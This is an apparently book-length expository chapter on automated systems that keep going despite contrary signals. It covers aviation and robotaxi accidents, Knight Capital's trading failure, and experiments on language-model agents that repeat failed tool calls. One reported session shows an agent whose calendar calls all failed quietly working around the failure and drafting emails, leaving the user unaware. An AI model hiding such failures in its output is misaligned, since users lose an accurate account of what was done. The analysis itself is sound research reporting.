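MCAS stopped for a few seconds when a pilot used the trim switches, but the autopilot in an earlier Airbus worked directly against the pilot's push on the controls. On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines A300 was approaching Nagoya, in Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. He accidentally moved the "go lever", which selects a go-around, the manoeuvre for abandoning a landing and climbing away. Thrust increased, and the aircraft rose above its glide path. The crew then engaged the autopilots while the go-around mode was still on, according to the official Japanese report, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996).

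The autopilot's default was now to climb. The captain wanted to land and told the first officer to push the control wheel forward. This moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the stabilizer, nose-down. The autopilot compensated by turning the whole stabilizer nose-up, from about 5 degrees to about 12, close to its limit, in roughly 20 seconds. For a short time the two movements nearly balanced, so the aircraft did not climb steeply, and the crew had little sign of how far the stabilizer had moved.

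The pilots later disconnected the autopilots, but the stabilizer stayed where it was. As the aircraft slowed, automatic stall protection applied full thrust, which on this type also raises the nose. The captain took over and soon abandoned the landing. The nose rose to more than 50 degrees, the speed fell and the aircraft stalled. The impact came about 100 seconds after the go lever moved. According to the Aviation Safety Network, 264 of the 271 people aboard died.

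The contrary signal in this accident was the first officer's push on the control column. An autopilot holding a climb should resist anything that forces the nose down, such as a gust, and this one resisted the push in the same way. A controller will resist corrections as well as disturbances unless its designers give it a way to distinguish them. Airbus had already offered airlines a modification in 1993 that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot pushed hard on the column in go-around mode, but China Airlines had not yet fitted it to this aircraft.

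If the autopilot disconnected under less force, a pilot could switch it off by leaning on the column and not notice, so the required force has to be a compromise. A simpler remedy was for the crew to cancel the go-around mode before pushing on the column. FlightGlobal reported that the Japanese investigators blamed both the design of the flight-control computers and the crew's errors and poor training. Better training can teach a crew which mode to cancel, but they still have to notice the mode in a sequence that lasts less than two minutes.

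### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, and the system tracked her until the collision. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows how the software discarded most of what the sensors had found.

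The system predicted where an object would go from its past positions and a "goal" that depended on its type. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Objects of unknown type had no goal, and the system treated them as stationary. When an object's classification changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions and predicted its path as if it had just appeared. The table gives the sequence in Tempe.

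| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating several times | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
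| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The woman was walking across the lanes from left to right. A few successive positions would have shown this, but the system discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Whenever a classification lasted long enough for a new history to begin, the system combined that short history with the goal it assigned to a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the left lane, beside the car. The goals it could assign did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from movement alone, but only for an object it consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

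At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds, it determined that this would no longer work and that avoiding a collision would take harder braking than its limits allowed. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, for such emergencies. The system withheld braking during that second so that it could check whether the hazard was real or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

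When the second was up, the system would brake as hard as permitted if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, without using its full braking to make the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, having slowed from 45 only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The lost tracking history probably mattered more than the delay, though the delay was the most conspicuous fault. The system also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared in each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had begun braking within that limit 1.2 seconds before the recorded impact, the impact speed would still have been 30 to 35 mph. With the limit of 20 that Uber adopted later, it would have been a little over 20 mph. Preventing the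 crash required a correct prediction several seconds earlier.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake in an emergency without delay. In Uber's simulation, the revised system identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. This result supports the NTSB's account of the mechanism, but it comes from the company. Because the simulation tested several changes together, it also does not show how much keeping past positions contributed. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

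The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes were not designed to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a monitor that did not depend on Uber's classifications or its delay would still have had a good chance of preventing the death.

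The operator was the fallback, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak safety procedures and oversight as contributing causes. It calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time if they had braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site.

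Uber's design made it hard for operators to stay attentive. In autumn 2017, the company had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. It recorded operators on camera but rarely checked the recordings. An operator whose car drives correctly for hours comes to expect it to continue, and the operator in this accident had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode.

### Knight Capital's warning messages

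People at Knight Capital, an American stock-trading firm, received warnings before the damage began, but the warnings were not connected to the software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in an October 2013 order against the firm.

Knight's order router took large "parent" orders from customers and sent smaller "child" orders to the market until it had filled the parent order. In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused an on-off marker that had once activated Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, where the marker still started Power Peg.

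By default, Power Peg kept sending child orders. It should have stopped when the parent order was full, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted completed shares to another part of the program and had not retested Power Peg afterwards. The old code could therefore no longer register completed trades, which were the contrary signals in this case.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August 2012, an internal system began sending a group of Knight's staff emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. Nothing in the software linked the error to the release of orders, so the emails would have been useful only if somebody had read one, understood it and stopped the router before the market opened.

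After the market opened, the router received 212 small customer orders and sent millions of child orders in response. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. Closing these positions cost more than $460 million.

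Knight's staff made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This override replaced a sound default with the faulty one, and those servers also started Power Peg when they received marked orders. Knight had no procedure for this kind of emergency, so its staff were diagnosing the fault on a live system.

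Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unintended positions built up, but had not connected it to any automatic control on orders. A supervisor could see the positions on a screen while the router continued to trade. An automatic stop at $2 million could have halted trading within moments and contained the loss, without anyone needing to know about Power Peg.

### Flights and trips that nobody investigated

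Investigations like these can give a good account of how a failure happened and in what order. Recordings show that the correct height was available on the Turkish aircraft and that the Uber system had detected the pedestrian in time. The investigations also distinguish failures that look similar from outside. Of the four points at which a signal can be lost, the Turkish autothrottle failed at the first and the Uber system mainly at the second.

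These investigations can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur, as the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight illustrates. The night before the crash, another crew flew it from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down on that flight too. The pilots used the cutout switches, continued to Jakarta and landed. In the maintenance log, they reported speed and altitude readings that disagreed and a warning light for control pressure. Engineers cleaned air lines and an electrical connector, ran tests and released the aircraft. Without the crash the next morning, the problem would probably have been recorded only as a routine repair.

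The Turkish aircraft has a similar history. In March 2009, Dutch investigators announced that its flight recorder contained the previous eight landings and that the same altimeter problem had occurred on two of them, both of which ended safely. The fault therefore appeared on three of the nine recorded approaches and caused one crash. Investigators examined this aircraft because it had crashed, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how often the fault occurs on other 737s.

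It is not known how often Uber's defaults were right in Tempe. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. On some of those trips, the one-second delay may have prevented needless hard braking, which can cause rear-end collisions. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Some of these could have happened because the test car braked for a false alarm, but the total does not show how many.

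Official reports also involve judgment about what to include. Duvar English's *Boeing's responsibility 'buried' in safety report on fatal 2009 Turkish Airlines crash* relays a New York Times finding that non-public expert reports had criticised Boeing's design choices and safety assessments more severely than the Dutch Safety Board's final report did. The readings and times in official reports are therefore firmer evidence than their division of blame. Estimating how common the fault is requires records that include uneventful trips, and the recalls and mileage figures of robotaxi fleets come closer to that than any crash report.

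## Robotaxis in service, 2025 and 2026

A robotaxi is a driverless taxi. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs several thousand in American cities. Its software had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that autumn, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA regulates vehicle safety in the United States, and a company that finds a safety defect has to file a recall report with it. For a robotaxi, the repair is usually a software update. Companies write these reports themselves and keep them short, but the reports often give a reason the car carried on, and they cover events in which nobody crashed.

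Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo issued at least five recalls over cars that kept going despite a signal to stop or keep out.

| Recall | Vehicles | Events described | What became of the contrary signal | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses (December 2025) | 3,067 | 12 citations | Outweighed by another rule | Software, November 2025 |
| Flooded roads (April 2026) | 3,791 | 1 | Detected, but the car only slowed | Limits on service at once; final repair still in development in May 2026 |
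| Freeway construction zones (June 2026) | 3,871 | 13 | Missed, or outweighed by other hazards | Software, June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes (November 2026) | 4,488 | 11 | Unclear | No freeway trips; software repair pending |
| Police hand signals (November 2026) | 4,488 | 1 | Apparently forgotten | Software, September to November 2026 |

### Stopped school buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the driver's side, is extended. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo approached such a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October.

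Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the general fault to a conflict between two rules. Waymo's cars are supposed to stop for school buses but also to stay out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. A stopped car's software could determine that the car was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way. The second rule already existed, but it began to cause trouble only after a software release dated 20 August 2025. That release changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior and reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

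So the cars had detected the bus and begun to respond correctly, but then a rule about moving out of the way overrode the flashing lights, much as the frost-protection rule overrode the bedroom thermometer in the heating example. The repair changed the ranking of the rules, so a car should now put staying stopped for a bus with its signals on ahead of moving out of the way.

This explanation does not cover every case. Atlanta's schools counted six passes from May 2025 onwards, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), so at least one happened before the August release. Waymo connects 12 citations to the fault, while Atlanta and the school district in Austin, Texas, had together counted 25 passes by late November. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports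 that Waymo also gave a different reason for the September incident, saying that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible to the car. If so, the car never received those signals, and a new ranking of rules would not have helped. But the car also drove past the bus's crossing arm, which NHTSA noted was extended. This bar swings out at the front of the bus to keep children from walking too close to the bumper.

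### Whether the repair worked

Waymo installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November 2025. On 20 November, the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) wrote to Waymo that its cars had passed 19 stopped buses since August, about 1.5 a week. In one case a student was still in the road. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) says that five of the passes came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. It demands that Waymo keep its cars off the road during the morning and afternoon school runs, which Waymo refused to do.

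Those five passes are weak evidence that the repair failed, because the latest was on 14 November, when some cars had not yet received the update. Later passes are stronger evidence. A car passed a bus on 1 December, and the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

That makes five passes in the eight weeks after 17 November, though about three of those weeks were school holidays. At the old rate there would have been about eight. The update did not end the problem, and these figures can't show whether it reduced the rate, because a count of five or fewer would occur by chance about one time in five even if nothing had changed. In early December, Waymo also took two cars to an Austin ISD car park and tested them for four hours around seven buses of different makes. The district's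 transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, an investigation into whether a repair was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the repair. Most would have happened after that date even if the update had halved the weekly rate, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the repair, and almost a year had passed since.

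Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. About 20 school weeks passed between the end of that month and the announcement. At 1.5 passes a week, Austin alone would have recorded about 30, so zero is good evidence of improvement, provided the bus cameras kept running and the cars kept serving the same streets at the same hours. It would also be consistent with the November 2025 update being inadequate and later changes working. NHTSA has not yet made a decision.

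### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

One of the January passes had a cause that the new ranking could not have prevented. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went past. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms. The car behind followed it, bringing the number of vehicles that passed the bus to six.

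This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report. The title of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further than the investigators, who have not yet named a probable cause. The preliminary report does not describe what the assistant could see. Someone who saw other cars drive past might have thought the signals were off, although drivers often copy one another.

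In this case the car was right to wait, until a person's wrong answer made it go. Waymo's software evidently acted on that one answer. Whether it should have depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose the car was 90 percent sure that the signals were on, and that assistants give the wrong answer one time in a hundred. After a "No", the probability that the signals are on falls to about 8 percent. If passing an active bus is 99 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait whenever that probability is above 1 percent. It should therefore have stayed where it was and asked somebody else. A second, independent "No" would lower the probability to about 0.1 percent, low enough to go. These numbers are invented, but a wait of a minute or so matters so much less than the risk to a child that a single answer is rarely enough.

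The NTSB is also investigating other school bus passes in Austin, including one on 25 March 2026, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months and thinks the December recall did not fully address the problem.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that the car was in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather and had no passengers.

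Slowing down is a sensible response to a large puddle, but if the water is too deep, the car still ends up in it. Waymo gives no cause for the defect but says it occurs only on faster roads. One plausible reason is that a car that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind, so a designer would want stronger evidence of danger before letting it stop there.

Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and conditions where they were likely to meet a flooded high-speed road. These measures don't improve how a car decides what to do when it reaches one, and they protect it only where somebody has foreseen the flood.

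### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway cases are harder to classify. In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs closing the entry ramps and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the Bay Area events to cars that gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. It does not specify which fault occurred on which occasion. Fixing the first requires changing how the car ranks hazards, while fixing the second requires better perception. The June update tried to fix both and also made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone.

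The cars in the seven Bay Area events share their software, and one kind of lane closure may have misled all the cars, so the events are not independent evidence of how often the cars fail.

Waymo began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June. The cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which describes the company's November filings. California's motor vehicle department then barred the cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". It also cited a car that had tried to get around a rolling roadblock, in which a police car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide and was still working on a repair when it announced the recall on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls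 self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports the company's statement that these events caused no collisions or injuries.

The recurrence suggests that the June update missed some kinds of closure. The public accounts do not include freeway mileage before and after the update, so whether incidents per mile rose or fell cannot be determined from them.

### An officer out of sight

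The other November recall followed a collision on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies gives this sequence, and a shorter account in The Straits Times matches it.

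Unlike a red light, which stays lit for as long as drivers have to obey it, an officer's signal lasts a second or two but stays in force until the officer gives another one, so a driver has to remember it. On this account, the car behaved as if the instruction had ended when it lost sight of the officer. It had detected the signal but not retained it, much as the Uber car in Tempe discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions.

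A car that retains an officer's instruction for too long will block the junction after the officer has left. The repair therefore needs a rule for when an instruction expires, but the press accounts do not describe one. Waymo began installing its update in mid-September, four months after the collision, and finished on 6 November.

### What fleet records leave out

Unlike crash investigations, Waymo's fleet records show which software each car was running on which day, so the company can connect a change in behaviour with a change in the program. The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the company dates the first known case of the school bus fault to 22 September. The records also show when a fault returns after a repair. Estimating how often the cars fail, however, requires a complete count of failures, the number of occasions on which the cars could have failed,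 and a comparable figure for human drivers.

The counts are incomplete because they include only the cases somebody noticed. Austin's bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo. The district found its cases when it reviewed camera footage after the news from Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. It had the footage because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. Los Angeles, where Waymo also operates, told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations around its buses. That may mean that the cars committed fewer violations there, or that nobody recorded them. NHTSA had only one media report when it opened its investigation, but it correctly judged from Waymo's mileage that there had probably been other cases.

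NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, sent in December 2025, asks Waymo how many times each of its cars had met a stopped school bus and when a remote assistant may let a car proceed past one. The published incident counts don't include the number of encounters, so readers can't calculate how often the cars pass the stopped buses they meet. The size of the fleet is also uncertain to outsiders. NHTSA estimated 2,000 vehicles in October 2025, but Waymo's recall two months later covered 3,067. By November 2026 the figure was 4,488, so incidents could have risen by almost half in a year even if no car performed worse.

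Comparing the cars with human drivers is harder still. Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before the camera programme. Waymo's cars made 24 illegal passes in about half a school year, when the total would have been about 3,500, so they accounted for roughly 0.7 percent. They did better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.7 percent of the vehicles that met a stopped bus in Austin, and the published figures do not include that share. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that its repaired software does better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo says its safety board reviewed rates for human drivers before deciding on the recall, but does not give them.

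In its best-known safety figures, Waymo claims 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer. A fair comparison needs human drivers on the same roads at the same times, because Waymo chooses where its cars go and withdraws them from freeways or flood-prone roads when they perform badly there.

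These figures may well be right, but they don't measure persistence. None of the known school bus passes caused a collision, so none of them affects the crash rate. The lack of collisions also doesn't prove that passing a bus is nearly harmless. About 30 passes were known in Austin and Atlanta by mid-January. By the rule of thumb that Section 2 applied to the Space Shuttle, 30 passes without a collision give 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about one pass in ten would end in a collision.

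## Experiments with language-model agents when tools fail or rules change unannounced

Unlike fleet records, experiments can give a complete count of failures, because the researchers choose when the default stops working and observe every time it does. Several groups have run such experiments on *language-model agents*, which are language models that act in steps by calling software tools and reading the results. Each agent works inside a *harness*, the software that runs its tool calls and controls what goes into its context, the text the model can read.

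### Finding another way after an error message

In the simplest experiments, a tool stops working and the error message gives the reason. For *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) wrote 830 test questions about databases. An agent could answer each question in at least two ways, for example with one function or with two simpler ones in sequence, and had to find suitable functions in a library of 4,450. In one version of the test, the researchers disabled a function needed for one way of answering but always left another way available. The error message told the agent that the function was unavailable and to try a different one.

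All five models tested on the full library lost more than a third of their accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 71.4 to 41.1 percent and GPT-4o from 60.5 to 38.4 percent. Larger versions of two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, answered more questions than smaller ones but were no better at coping with a disabled function.

The models' errors probably came less from persisting with a failed function than from trouble finding a replacement. Gemini answered 489 questions wrongly when functions failed, but it would have missed about 237 even with everything working. In 57 percent of the 489 cases, the right functions never appeared in its search results, and in another 26 percent they appeared but Gemini did not use them. When the researchers gave Qwen 2.5 only the three functions relevant to a question, so it did not have to search, disabling a function did little harm.

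Persistence was easier to see when Wang, Hager and colleagues removed every useful function, which made the questions impossible to answer. Llama 3.3 often gave up before using all its turns, while Qwen 2.5 usually kept trying until it ran out. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers left out the newest commercial ones because of cost.

### Why a failed call becomes more likely

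Agents sometimes repeat a call that has just failed, and developers often blame the model for not understanding the error message. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested that explanation on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

Suppose an agent should write find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann') but writes find_contacts, a tool that does not exist. A standard harness adds the wrong call and the error message to the context, then asks the model to continue. Gumaan measured how likely the model was to write the wrong call before and after the harness added this record. The measure is

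G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C + record)

where a is the failed call, C is the context before the attempt, and π is the probability the model assigns to the call. If the error message does its job, the failed call becomes less likely and G is positive.

G was negative for all six models. In a simulated office with twelve tools, the natural logarithm of the failed call's probability rose by 17.4 on average. That is about 1.03 for each token (a word or part of a word) in the call, which multiplies each token's probability by about 2.8. Gumaan also compared four candidate calls for each step: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of their combined probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

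If the models had always picked the most likely next token, they would have repeated the failed call verbatim in 19 percent of cases on average. None would have written that call before the failure. The smallest model would have repeated it in 43 percent of cases, while two others would never have done so.

The record could have this effect because it puts the text of the call in the model's context, which the model tends to copy, or because it shows that the call failed. To separate these causes, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." The logarithm of the probability still rose by 14.5, which only the presence of the call could explain. Replacing the neutral reply with the real error message added another 2.8. Copying therefore accounts for 14.5 of the total increase of 17.4, or 83 percent. If the error message had led the models to try something else, it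 would have lowered the probability.

The error message lowered the logarithm slightly in a second set of tests, where three of the models repaired short Python programs and Python itself produced the error messages. For one model, the error message lowered the logarithm by 0.7, while copying raised it by 71. The models could apparently process some of the message, but copying had a far stronger effect.

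Copying should also favour the correct call, which usually differs from the failed one by a single name or value. The correct call's log-probability did rise by 4.3, but the failed call's rose by about 13 more than that. The wording of the error message made no measurable difference, even when it named the argument the model should have used. Quoting the failed call in the message raised that call's log-probability by another 0.7, and a second failure of the same call raised it by 3.3. Each recorded failure made these models more likely to repeat the call, whereas each failure of the key in the chest puzzle was a reason to use it less.

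### Remedies for repeated calls

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, choose its own actions on 24 office tasks, with up to six steps per task. The table compares six versions of the harness. A loop means the agent used all its steps and repeated an action.

| What the harness did after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Runs ending in a loop |
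|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced the call with a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Deleted the failed attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Recorded the call and blocked exact repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Used the description and blocked exact repeats | 33% | 7% | 4% |

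Deleting the failed attempt gave the worst results, although earlier work had recommended it. Deleting it restores the context that led to the failure, so a model that always picks the most likely token writes the same call again. A model that picks tokens partly at random would not repeat the call every time.

Replacing the call with a short description of the kind of error removed 76 percent of the rise in probability across the six models. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well on the models where Gumaan tried it, so the benefit came from removing the call, not from explaining the error.

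Blocking works at a later stage, where the harness prevents the model from completing any string that has already failed. In one run, the model kept the same bad call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, which avoided an exact repeat but did not fix the call.

None of the remedies aimed at copying increased the number of tasks solved. About 18 percent of the model's actions were ordinary prose where the harness needed a tool call, and changing the record of failures cannot fix that. The instruction not to repeat calls raised the success rate by 17 percentage points (95 percent interval, 4 to 33) but did not clearly reduce repeats. Gumaan does not claim to know why. Blocking repeats would also be harmful when tools fail at random, as when a website times out, because a retry often works.

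These results may not hold for large models, because the effect was weaker in the larger models of each family. For the SmolLM2 models, the rise per token fell from 1.21 at 135 million parameters to 0.71 at 1.7 billion. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against relying on it. Some evidence suggests that a model's own earlier output still matters at a larger size. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B kept its first answer more often when that answer was visible, although the context in their experiment did not record the answer as a failure.

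### A silent change in the tools that work

Ye (2026) tested much larger models in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*. The design comes from a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. In psychology, *set-shifting* means switching to a new rule when feedback shows that the old one no longer works.

In Ye's main experiment, an agent handled 90 requests to schedule meetings. It had three groups of calendar tools, A, B and C, which did the same job, but only one group worked at any time. Calls to the other two returned only a failure notice, and nothing in the tools' names or descriptions showed which group was working. Group A worked for the first 15 requests and group B for the next 25.

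Ye then saved the session and continued it in three copies. Group A worked again in the first, group C worked for the first time in the second, and group B kept working in the third, the control. After 25 more requests, each copy split again in the same way. All the copies had the same history up to the split, so a consistent difference between a changed copy and the control must come from the change. Ye ran 16 of these branching sessions with each of four models.

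The accuracy score is the share of an agent's calendar calls that went to the working group after each change, multiplied across all changes. An agent that sends half its calls to the working group after each of two changes scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. An agent that calls one tool from every group on every request scores 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.11, even though it always reaches a tool that works. The score measures how exclusively an agent uses the working group, so Ye also reports how many requests the agent completed.

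The table gives both figures for the 25 requests after the first split, with the accuracy score in brackets. The score also includes the earlier change from A to B.

| Model | A works again | B still works (control) | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% (0.27) | 98% (0.28) | 87% (0.14) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75% (0.41) | 94% (0.82) | 66% (0.38) |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 99% (0.31) | 100% (0.22) | 60% (0.06) |
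| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74% (0.45) | 80% (0.64) | 39% (0.15) |

GPT-5.5's low score has little to do with persistence. It habitually called several groups, so it scored 0.28 in the control, where nothing changed, and 0.27 when group A came back. It completed almost every request. DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually committed to one group, which gave it the best score in the control. When the working group changed, its score fell by half and it completed fewer requests. All four models completed the fewest requests when the working group was one that had never worked before.

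Most of the agents settled into a fixed routine a few requests after a change. Ye counted a routine as fixed if the agent called the same set of groups on every request until the next change. MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did this in 66 percent of the periods between changes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 50 percent and GPT-5.5 in 9 percent.

In one session, DeepSeek-V4-Pro settled on group A at the start and ignored the changes to B and then C. On the first request after the change to C, it called two tools from group A and noted "All failed". It then took a meeting time from a time-zone tool instead and drafted the email. It followed the same routine for the rest of the 25 requests. A user who saw only the drafts might not have known that the calendar lookups had failed.

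A *perseverative error* is a mistake made by still applying an old rule after it has changed. Returning to group B after group C took over counts as one only if the agent had previously settled on B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had settled on B in 12 of its 16 sessions and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 10. In those sessions, they returned to B on 100 and 93 percent, respectively, of the requests where they failed to use C, so their errors fit the definition. MiMo-V2.5 had settled on B in only two sessions, so most of its errors do not.

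Ye tried to correct the routines by telling the models to reuse the tool that had just succeeded and to change groups as soon as it failed. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but the other two models' scores hardly changed. The instruction describes almost exactly the behaviour that the score rewards. It also suits these tools unusually well, because a group that stopped working stayed broken at least until the next change. If tools failed at random instead, an agent that switched after every failure would often abandon a good default.

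Making the error message clearer had less effect. When failed tools returned a message saying they were temporarily unavailable, the scores of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed about the same, although Ye ran only four or five sessions with each. Changing the descriptions of the tools had more effect. In two other sets of tools, Ye described the groups either as parts of one service or as rival providers. In 53 of 64 matched pairs, the agents used fewer groups per request when the groups were described as rivals, which is reasonable because a user doesn't need the same report from four competing providers.

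These sessions offer only indirect evidence on whether large models copy their failed calls. When group C took over, the context already contained the agent's calls from 40 requests, which could have encouraged the fixed routines, but Ye did not test this by removing them. The two stronger models responded well to an instruction, whereas the small models were just as likely to repeat a failed call when Gumaan told them not to. Running Gumaan's comparison with a neutral reply on large models would answer the question directly and take only a few hundred calculations per model.

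### Planted answers that agents saw and did not use

An agent can also miss useful information when its tools work. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions where agents would come across them, for example in a file named solution.sh in the working folder. They counted how often an agent saw the solution and how often it opened or ran it. They tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Command A Reasoning with extra training.

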